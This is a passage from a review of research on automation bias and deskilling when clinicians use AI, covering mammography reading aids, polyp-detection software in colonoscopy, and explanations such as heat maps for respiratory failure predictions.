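| Unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. With those six excluded, readers who used the software recalled 33% of the cancers the software had not marked, compared with 54% for readers who did not use it.

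The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the software also did somewhat worse on cancers it had marked correctly, where it should have helped. That difference could be chance, or these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But the gap on unmarked cancers was nearly three times as large, so reluctance is unlikely to explain all of it.

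Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the software made so many false marks that readers took a film with no marks to be probably normal. Some readers may have stopped searching such films early. Others may have noticed the abnormality but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it, even though the designers had intended the marks only to show readers where to look. Either way, the readers made omission errors, as the medical students did when the prescribing software raised no alert.

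The technology spread anyway, at an estimated cost of over $400 million a year. Large US studies by Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no gain in accuracy from using it, and Kunar cites both as evidence that it did little for cancer detection. US rules required radiologists to read each image unaided before looking at the software's marks, so requiring this order was evidently not enough to make the software useful.

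### Wrong suggestions during the reading

Newer AI can suggest a conclusion as well as a place to look. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps determine whether a woman needs further tests. The screen showed them a category that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. This category was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

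| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. Radiologists in this group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, a commission error that can lead to unnecessary tests.

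As in the study of autism diagnosis, the experiment had no unaided readings of the same cases for comparison. Counting only exact matches also treats small disagreements the same as large ones. *Augmentation or erosion* cautions that the results describe responses to a simulated product with a high error rate. Dratsch proposed showing the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment tested none of these.

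In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how a commercial AI, including its real mistakes, affected mammogram readers. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI marked suspicious areas and scored each out of 100. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that with the AI they fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. That drop seems too small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity, so the readers may have looked at some of the cancers and judged them harmless.

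When readers examined images from 14 healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. One possible reason for this surprising result is that a mark with a low score can reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas and scored them at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without the AI, and two did so with it.

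Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a similar shift when their radiologists reread the 758 mammograms with software from the same company. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The two readers changed their assessment from suspicious to normal 168 times and from normal to suspicious only six times. After the consensus discussions, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without the AI and caught 16 that they had missed without it. The researchers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, where radiologists are normally cautious about recalling women, and using the AI moved the readers back towards that caution. Part of the lost sensitivity in such experiments may therefore come from the AI undoing the effect of reading a set with an unusually high proportion of cancers.

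### Showing the AI after a first answer

If the AI's opinion influences radiologists while they read, an obvious remedy is to show it afterwards. Kunar tested this by showing the same marks at different times. In one session, twenty volunteers, none trained as radiologists, each searched 1,000 mammograms with the marks visible from the start. Of these mammograms, 100 contained a cancer. In another session, the volunteers answered first, then saw the marks and answered again.

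Overall, participants missed 29% of cancers when they saw the software's marks from the start and 21% when they answered before seeing them. False alarms did not differ significantly. The benefit came from cases where the software had marked the wrong place. When it had marked the cancer correctly, participants who answered first missed more (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they were defending their own answer. When a cancer had no mark, the order made no clear difference. The value of answering first therefore depends on how often the software is wrong, and on whether it marks the wrong place or leaves the cancer unmarked. As the marks improve, the cancers missed by overruling correct marks matter more.

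In an earlier experiment, the volunteers could choose whether to see the marks after answering. They chose to see them only 34% of the time. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms. Progressive disclosure could have the same effects.

Du-Crow and colleagues objected that the answer-first order may make people search less carefully, because they know that software will check their answer. Eye tracking showed that people who expected this check did look at less of the image. Kunar also discusses this objection, but found in an experiment that the answer-first order still reduced misses overall.

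Radiologists may gain less from reading the images before seeing the AI's opinion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 experiment in Milan, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step, making them wrong but plausible. When a wrong suggestion came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When it came after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (34%). Heat maps showing the areas that influenced the AI roughly halved both rates, but everyone used them in the last of three rounds on the same images, so practice may have contributed.

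In this experiment, answering first barely protected the radiologists. The result might differ from Kunar's because a reader can check a marked area by looking at it, while a category that is only one step off is hard to disprove. Radiologists can also change an answer because they have re-examined the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists changed their category because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and about as many changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

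### PRAIM: a warning after the decision

Germany's PRAIM study used a more selective version of this order in live screening. The software, Vara MG, tagged about 57% of examinations as normal in the worklist, so radiologists saw that rating before they opened the images. It rated another 1.5% as highly suspicious but hid this rating at first. The radiologist read these images unaided, and a warning outlining the suspicious area appeared only if they called the images normal. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the warning. The software showed no rating for the remaining 42% or so, which is a form of selective prediction.

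At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women. The software rated 3,959 of their examinations highly suspicious and showed a warning in 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 warnings (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every eleven warnings shown. The warning interrupted fewer than one examination in a hundred, a modest burden for the number of cancers found.

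Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the AI's warnings. This is probably too strong, because another radiologist also read each of these mammograms and might have flagged some of the cancers without help. Some of the 1,156 rejected warnings were surely false alarms, but others may have been correct, and only two to three years of follow-up can show how many.

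The "normal" tag carries the opposite risk, because automation bias could make radiologists miss cancers. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce needless recalls. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those without an AI opinion. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software considered normal. In the control group, where nobody submitted a report using the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36. But these numbers are small, and the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of women with these examinations (1.2% against 1.1%), which careless reading would not produce. Even if the tags did cause 16 missed cancers, the warnings led to many more diagnoses than that.

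The biggest problem with PRAIM is that radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because notes made in it did not display properly in other programs at the consensus meeting. The switching left the control group with more of the difficult cases, and the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan.

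They instead estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given who read it and whether the software classified it as normal, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. After this adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The unadjusted figures were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment also reversed the difference in recall rates, which were higher with AI before it (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) and slightly lower after it (37.4 against 38.3).

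The method performed well in the researchers' simulations, and a placebo analysis found almost no effect where there should have been none. Still, the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on whether the researchers adjusted for the right factors. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that does not always become dangerous, so some of the additional diagnoses may not have benefited the women. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

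### MASAI: a score that decides how many people look

Sweden's MASAI trial avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises earlier results, in which screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and AI support reduced the reading work by 44%.

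Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, are a better measure of what radiologists miss than the number of cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that interval is below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the AI-supported method met their standard, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, so detecting more harmless early growths is unlikely to explain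 the gain.

This is the strongest evidence here against a serious complacency problem in live use. If low scores had made radiologists much more careless, and nothing else had compensated, interval cancers should have increased. However, the trial measured only the net effect, and the marks may have helped radiologists find some cancers while low scores led them to miss others. Low-scoring examinations deserve attention because only one person reads them. In Norwegian data, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader, although some may not have been visible to anyone.

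Sorting also concentrates cancers among the examinations with a score of 10 and makes them rarer among the rest. The results of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that radiologists would recall more readily in the high-scoring group and less readily in the low-scoring one. MASAI changed the proportion of cancers in each group at the same time as the marks, the number of readers and the use of AI itself, so its results cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

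PRAIM has the same limitation because it compared screening with and without AI, not two displays of the same AI. To learn whether a warning after the decision works better than marks from the start, a screening programme would have to randomly assign radiologists to one or the other, with the same model and threshold, and count interval cancers. Neither study tested whether using AI affected how well radiologists read mammograms without it.

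## Colonoscopy: continuous AI marking and unaided skill

Researchers have looked for such an effect in colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The endoscopist pushes the tube to the far end of the bowel, then searches the lining on a video screen while slowly pulling the tube back. They look mainly for adenomas, which are polyps (growths on the lining) that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of how well an endoscopist searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

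Polyp-detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Some systems also play a sound. A radiologist can read a mammogram before seeing the AI's marks because the image stays on the screen. In a colonoscopy, the bowel wall keeps moving out of view, so the software marks possible polyps at once. Giving the endoscopist an unaided first look would mean inspecting the bowel twice. EndoMind, a system from the University Hospital Würzburg, takes a median of 130 milliseconds to draw a box, according to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*. Many boxes are false alarms. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them brief.

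### Detection with the AI on

In most randomised trials, endoscopists find more adenomas with the AI's boxes than without them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which the detection rate rose by 8.1 percentage points. Results vary widely between trials. A Danish trial of 795 patients, reported in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a rate of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. The German trial of EndoMind, with 914 patients, found 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its ten endoscopists had each done more than 10,000 colonoscopies, which left less room for improvement, and the trial was too small to detect a modest gain.

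*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, notes that many of the additional adenomas found with AI are tiny and that no randomised trial has yet shown a reduction in bowel cancer or deaths from it. Endoscopists using the software also remove roughly 11% to 39% more polyps that are not precancerous, and each removal adds a small risk and a laboratory test. The American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation on the software, and its European counterpart recommends it only weakly.

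### The Polish study

Four Polish centres installed polyp-detection software in late 2021 for a randomised trial of bowel cancer screening. The AI switched on automatically for some days and off for others, so the endoscopists did not choose when to use it. In a separate analysis, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the about three months before installation (795 patients) with those done without AI in the three months after it (648 patients), when the same doctors were using the AI on other days. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

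The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Only four of the 19 endoscopists improved. Each of the 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

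Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this happens because doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. People usually call the effect deskilling, which means that an ability decays because a machine has taken over the work that kept it in practice. The suggested explanation sounds more like complacency carried over from working with the AI than a lost ability to recognise an adenoma, and complacency would probably be easier to reverse.

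In the same three months, the detection rate with the AI on was 25.3% (734 patients), higher than on the days without AI but no higher than before the centres had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues infer that trials may exaggerate the software's benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group have also been using it and may search less well without it. But something else may have lowered detection for everyone that winter, with the AI making up about half of the loss, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

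### Objections and replies

An obvious candidate is a heavier workload. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued that tired or hurried doctors might have found less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the change as a possible confounder. They had no record of how long the endoscopists spent searching each bowel, which would have been the most direct check on whether they were rushing.

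Patients in the second period were also slightly younger (a median of 59 against 62), and younger people have far fewer adenomas. More of them were men (45.4% against 38.0%), who have more adenomas than women. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but their model only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or older, and they did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

The result is also fragile because the study included few doctors. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's fall could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that part of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But the rate fell in all four centres and for most of the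 endoscopists, so unusually good early results from one or two doctors can't explain the decline, though a heavier workload could, since it affected every centre.

Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought changed habits more likely. The researchers defend their finding by arguing that such a short period left little time for experienced doctors to change for other reasons. This argument counts against slow trends, but not against a sudden change such as the suspension of screening. In December 2025, replying to letters about the study, they described it as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect was real.

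In one of those letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but dispute its meaning. They propose that endoscopists with reliable software practise spotting polyps less and give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing every fold of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data show no gain elsewhere that would offset the missed adenomas.

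The harm from the misses is unclear. The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after installation (0.063) as before (0.062), and eight cancers compared with six. The additional misses were therefore probably small growths, though these numbers are too low to rule out a drop in detection of dangerous ones. The detection rate also excluded sessile serrated lesions, another kind of precancerous growth that takes more effort to see. In a second letter, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov expressed concern that AI does little to help find these lesions, and the researchers agreed that the drop in detection might be larger if they were counted.

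### Later studies

The best test since then is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the endoscopists had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

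| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on, but neither group performed detectably better or worse after losing it than before getting it. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but is compatible with a smaller one. The inexperienced group's result is harder to interpret because they had about 17 months between the first and last phases to improve naturally, which could hide a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

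The two studies' results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which may account for most of the decline in detection in the Polish study.

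A Japanese hospital had an arrangement closer to the Polish one, with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Kudo, Ide and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched patients and found no decline in detection rates in the rooms without AI. Endoscopists who started with high rates maintained or improved them, and the others' rates did not change. Endoscopists can improve for unrelated reasons over three years, so this result too could conceal some loss of unaided skill.

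Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more worrying result in the Japanese data: endoscopists had found about twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI (31 against 16). Henry and East suggest that the boxes may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers point out that the counts were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so an endoscopist would hardly need AI to see them. They think the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching did not account for. This is the more likely explanation, since a distraction strong enough to hide a 2 cm tumour should have shown up in the randomised trials.

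*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later did better than those who learned without it, but it studied only six people. *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of lost skill after AI use in only one study, the Polish one. A lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists now looks less likely than it did in 2025. A temporary drop in effort on days without AI is still plausible, but nobody has yet run the randomised crossover trial that could confirm it.

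### Where endoscopists look, and when they stop responding

Eye tracking should show whether the boxes change how people search. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), 21 endoscopy staff, about half of them novices, watched 29 short colonoscopy videos twice, once with boxes and once without, and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. Among the 17 with usable eye recordings, the median distance their eyes travelled per video was 233 cm with the boxes and 249 cm without. On videos that contained no polyp, where they had to keep searching, it was 330 cm with the boxes and 369 cm without. The researchers suspect that people were waiting for a box to appear.

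Participants found polyps about as quickly with the boxes (2.90 seconds) as without them (2.97 seconds), even though the software took a median of only 1.16 seconds. This may be because they had to check each box. With the boxes, they also mistook normal bowel lining for a polyp more often, a median of six times instead of four. They found 16 of the 17 polyps either way, so the experiment does not show that the shorter eye movements made them miss more polyps. However, they were watching clips much shorter than a real examination, and they were not steering a camera. Radboud University Medical Center has completed a registered eye-tracking study during live colonoscopies of 52 patients, which could resolve some of these uncertainties.

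Endoscopists can also start to ignore the boxes. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal by their order in the doctor's day (*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*). With AI, the adenoma detection rate was 49.9% in the first three procedures and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40% all day. General tiredness should have lowered both rates, so alert fatigue is a plausible explanation, although the researchers did not measure how doctors responded to individual boxes. The steady rate without AI is also weak evidence that workload does not fully explain the Polish result.

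Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that those early in their careers often responded to every box, while those in mid-career searched for themselves and treated the AI as a safety net. Most of the late-career doctors had stopped using it because the false alarms distracted them. The sample is too small to establish a pattern by career stage, but the interviews suggest that some doctors rely too much on the same kind of AI marking that others rely on too little.

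### Changing the display

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, said that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now" (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Most proposed solutions are untested.

The most popular proposed remedy is the AI-off session, a period of routine work or simulation without the software. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend these sessions for trainees. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend them more generally, and add that hospitals should track detection with and without AI separately. Tracking would take few resources and help hospitals spot a problem early. The sessions are less convincing, because the Polish centres already had the AI off for nearly half of their colonoscopies after installation, and detection fell in those colonoscopies. If the AI caused the fall, switching it off regularly did not prevent it.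 Sessions with feedback on what the doctor missed might work better. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest studying cognitive forcing.

The software could also show fewer boxes, or show them later. Troya and colleagues suggest suppressing boxes that last less than a second, which their participants looked at for only a quarter of the time they were on screen. This would delay every other box by a second, because the software has to wait that long to know whether a box will last. At the speeds in their experiment, the box would still usually appear before the endoscopist noticed the polyp. A delay of about two seconds would give a typical endoscopist a real chance to find the polyp first, but one that crossed the screen quickly might be gone before the software marked it.

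An on-request display would hide the boxes until the endoscopist asked for them. Some of the mid-career doctors whom Barkun and colleagues interviewed already use the AI in a similar way, to recheck areas they are unsure about. An on-request display would reduce distraction, but it can't help with a polyp the doctor has no reason to suspect. In Kunar's mammogram experiment, volunteers who could choose whether to see the marks usually chose not to, and they missed more cancers. There appears to be no colonoscopy trial of either delayed or on-request boxes, and *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) finds no consensus on how endoscopists and the software should work together.

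Researchers in Japan have tested a different kind of cue, which tells endoscopists where to look but leaves them to find the polyps themselves. Earlier work reviewed in *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* had linked looking at the edges of the screen with finding more polyps. In a randomised trial with 400 patients and 18 endoscopists, an eye tracker played a high tone when the doctor looked at the outer part of the screen and a low warning tone when they did not. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* reports a detection rate of 53.3% with the tones and 39.2% without them, with no significant difference in the time spent looking. Detection of advanced adenomas did not increase. Only endoscopists who had seldom looked at the edges before improved.

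## Respiratory failure cases: explaining a prediction or withholding it

An endoscopist can check a box on the screen by looking at the spot it surrounds, but a prediction about a whole patient is harder to check because the evidence is spread across the history, examination, blood tests and X-ray. Acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop getting enough oxygen into the blood or enough carbon dioxide out of it, is a typical example. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. They can look alike at the bedside, and a patient may have more than one. Each needs different treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

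A University of Michigan group led by Sarah Jabbour has used this task to test two ways of protecting clinicians from an AI's mistakes. In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, the software explained its predictions so that clinicians could notice when one had a poor basis. In a second experiment, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, the software withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong.

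### An AI with a planted bias

The 2023 experiment was a vignette study, in which clinicians judge written cases instead of treating patients. It included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each case gave a real patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and the clinicians estimated how likely each of the three causes was. They judged two cases without AI, then six with an AI's estimates on the screen. For a ninth case, they received advice from a hypothetical colleague instead, according to the magazine The Hospitalist.

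Three of the six AI cases came with predictions from a standard model. In the other three, the researchers biased the prediction for one cause of respiratory failure. *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the study's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes three biased models. One always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third always rated COPD as highly likely when the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases.

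The biases imitate a common fault in machine learning, in which a model learns to rely on a feature that accompanies a disease in its training data but is not a sign of it. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of heart failure in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. If doctors have underdiagnosed it in women, a model trained on their records may learn that being female lowers the risk.

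The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the accuracy in each condition.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard predictions | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
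| Standard predictions with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With biased predictions, the heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore can't rule out that heat maps help somewhat. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians doing about four points worse than with no AI.

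Without heat maps, clinicians gained 2.9 points from standard predictions and lost 11.3 from biased ones, so the average gain would disappear if roughly a fifth of cases had biased predictions. Even if a hospital's overall results improved with the pneumonia model, its patients over 80 could receive worse diagnoses than before. In an editorial published with the study, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues similarly argued that deferring to a model may benefit the patients it suits and harm the others.

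### Why the heat maps did not expose the bias

A heat map is a layer of colour over an image, brightest where the image most influenced the model's prediction. On the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's map highlighted an area of the left lung, where a doctor would also look. The researchers had actually trained the biased pneumonia model to estimate age, so its map highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and spine, because bones lose density as people get older. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so the map made it plain that the prediction was unrelated to pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

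To benefit from that map, a clinician had to know that the colour marks what influenced the model, which is not necessarily where the disease is. They then had to notice that the colour lay on bone, conclude that the prediction was worthless, and diagnose the patient without it. Jabbour said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating" as well as the explanation itself. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so they had little reason to look for a problem.

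A heat map in the right place is also weak evidence that the model's diagnosis is correct, because a model can rely on the relevant part of the lung and still mistake fluid from heart failure for pneumonia. The map would look much the same. Heat maps can reveal only errors that come from relying on the wrong part of the image. The planted biases were crude too. A real model might raise its pneumonia estimate slightly in older patients while still relying mostly on the lungs. That bias would do less damage in each case but would be harder to see on a map.

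### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Many other kinds of explanation have had disappointing results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, for example by listing the features that counted most. This may help an engineer debug the model, but it does not show a doctor whether this patient has pneumonia.

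In Fok and Weld's clearest example, an AI claims that a maze has a way out. To check this unaided, a person has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes far less time. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. They also note that a path crossing a wall shows that the AI's reason is bad, but not that the maze has no exit. Similarly, when a clinician sees a heat map over the bones, the patient might still have pneumonia.

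Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments and asked whether people working with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The people with an AI did so in all five results where the explanation let them verify the AI's answer. They failed to do so in 21 of the other 24, including one on sepsis treatment, and in the remaining three they succeeded but did just as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they could see how each experiment had turned out.

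Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea more directly by varying the effort needed to check the AI's answer. They treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of solving or checking a problem against the effortless option of accepting the AI's answer. On this view, an explanation changes the choice only if it makes checking much easier. In five experiments, 731 online participants solved mazes with help from an AI that picked the correct exit out of four 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

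In small and medium mazes, showing the path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest ones, which took a lot of work to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance. The explanation helped less when the researchers gave the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. This suggests that people check more when they have more to gain from being right, which is relevant to hospitals, though a doctor with a full ward also has less time to spare for checking.

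By this standard a heat map is a poor explanation. To check the prediction, a clinician must still do the whole task of reading the X-ray, weighing it against the history and blood tests, and reaching a diagnosis. Some medical explanations could be quicker to check. If the software wrote that a patient had a weak heart on last year's scan and linked to the report, the clinician could confirm that in seconds. But that would not establish that heart failure caused this episode, so only part of the diagnosis would be quick to verify.

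Written reasoning from a large language model might do better, because doctors can compare each step with what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Radiologists who saw the model's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

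Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors to find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses give little support for this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when it came with little or none. When the model listed five possible diagnoses, radiologists followed a wrong first entry between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). The reasoning made no significant difference when the researchers kept only the cases on which all the formats were right or all were wrong, although it kept an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. Good reasoning most likely persuades doctors to accept right answers they would otherwise have rejected.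 This usefully reduces under-reliance, but it does not protect patients when the model is wrong.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which clinicians who received explanations were better at both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also found over-reliance in some studies, particularly where explanations were very reassuring or time was short. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), another review, found that whether the AI was right and clinicians' prior attitudes to AI had more consistent effects than whether an explanation was provided.

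In workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, 84% of participants, who included clinicians, patients, students and other staff, rated human review of automated decisions as critical, more than for any other measure (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026, *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*). But the Michigan results give reason to doubt that reviewers will recognise a bad prediction, even with an explanation beside it. The obvious alternative is to withhold bad predictions from reviewers.

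### Withholding as a rule

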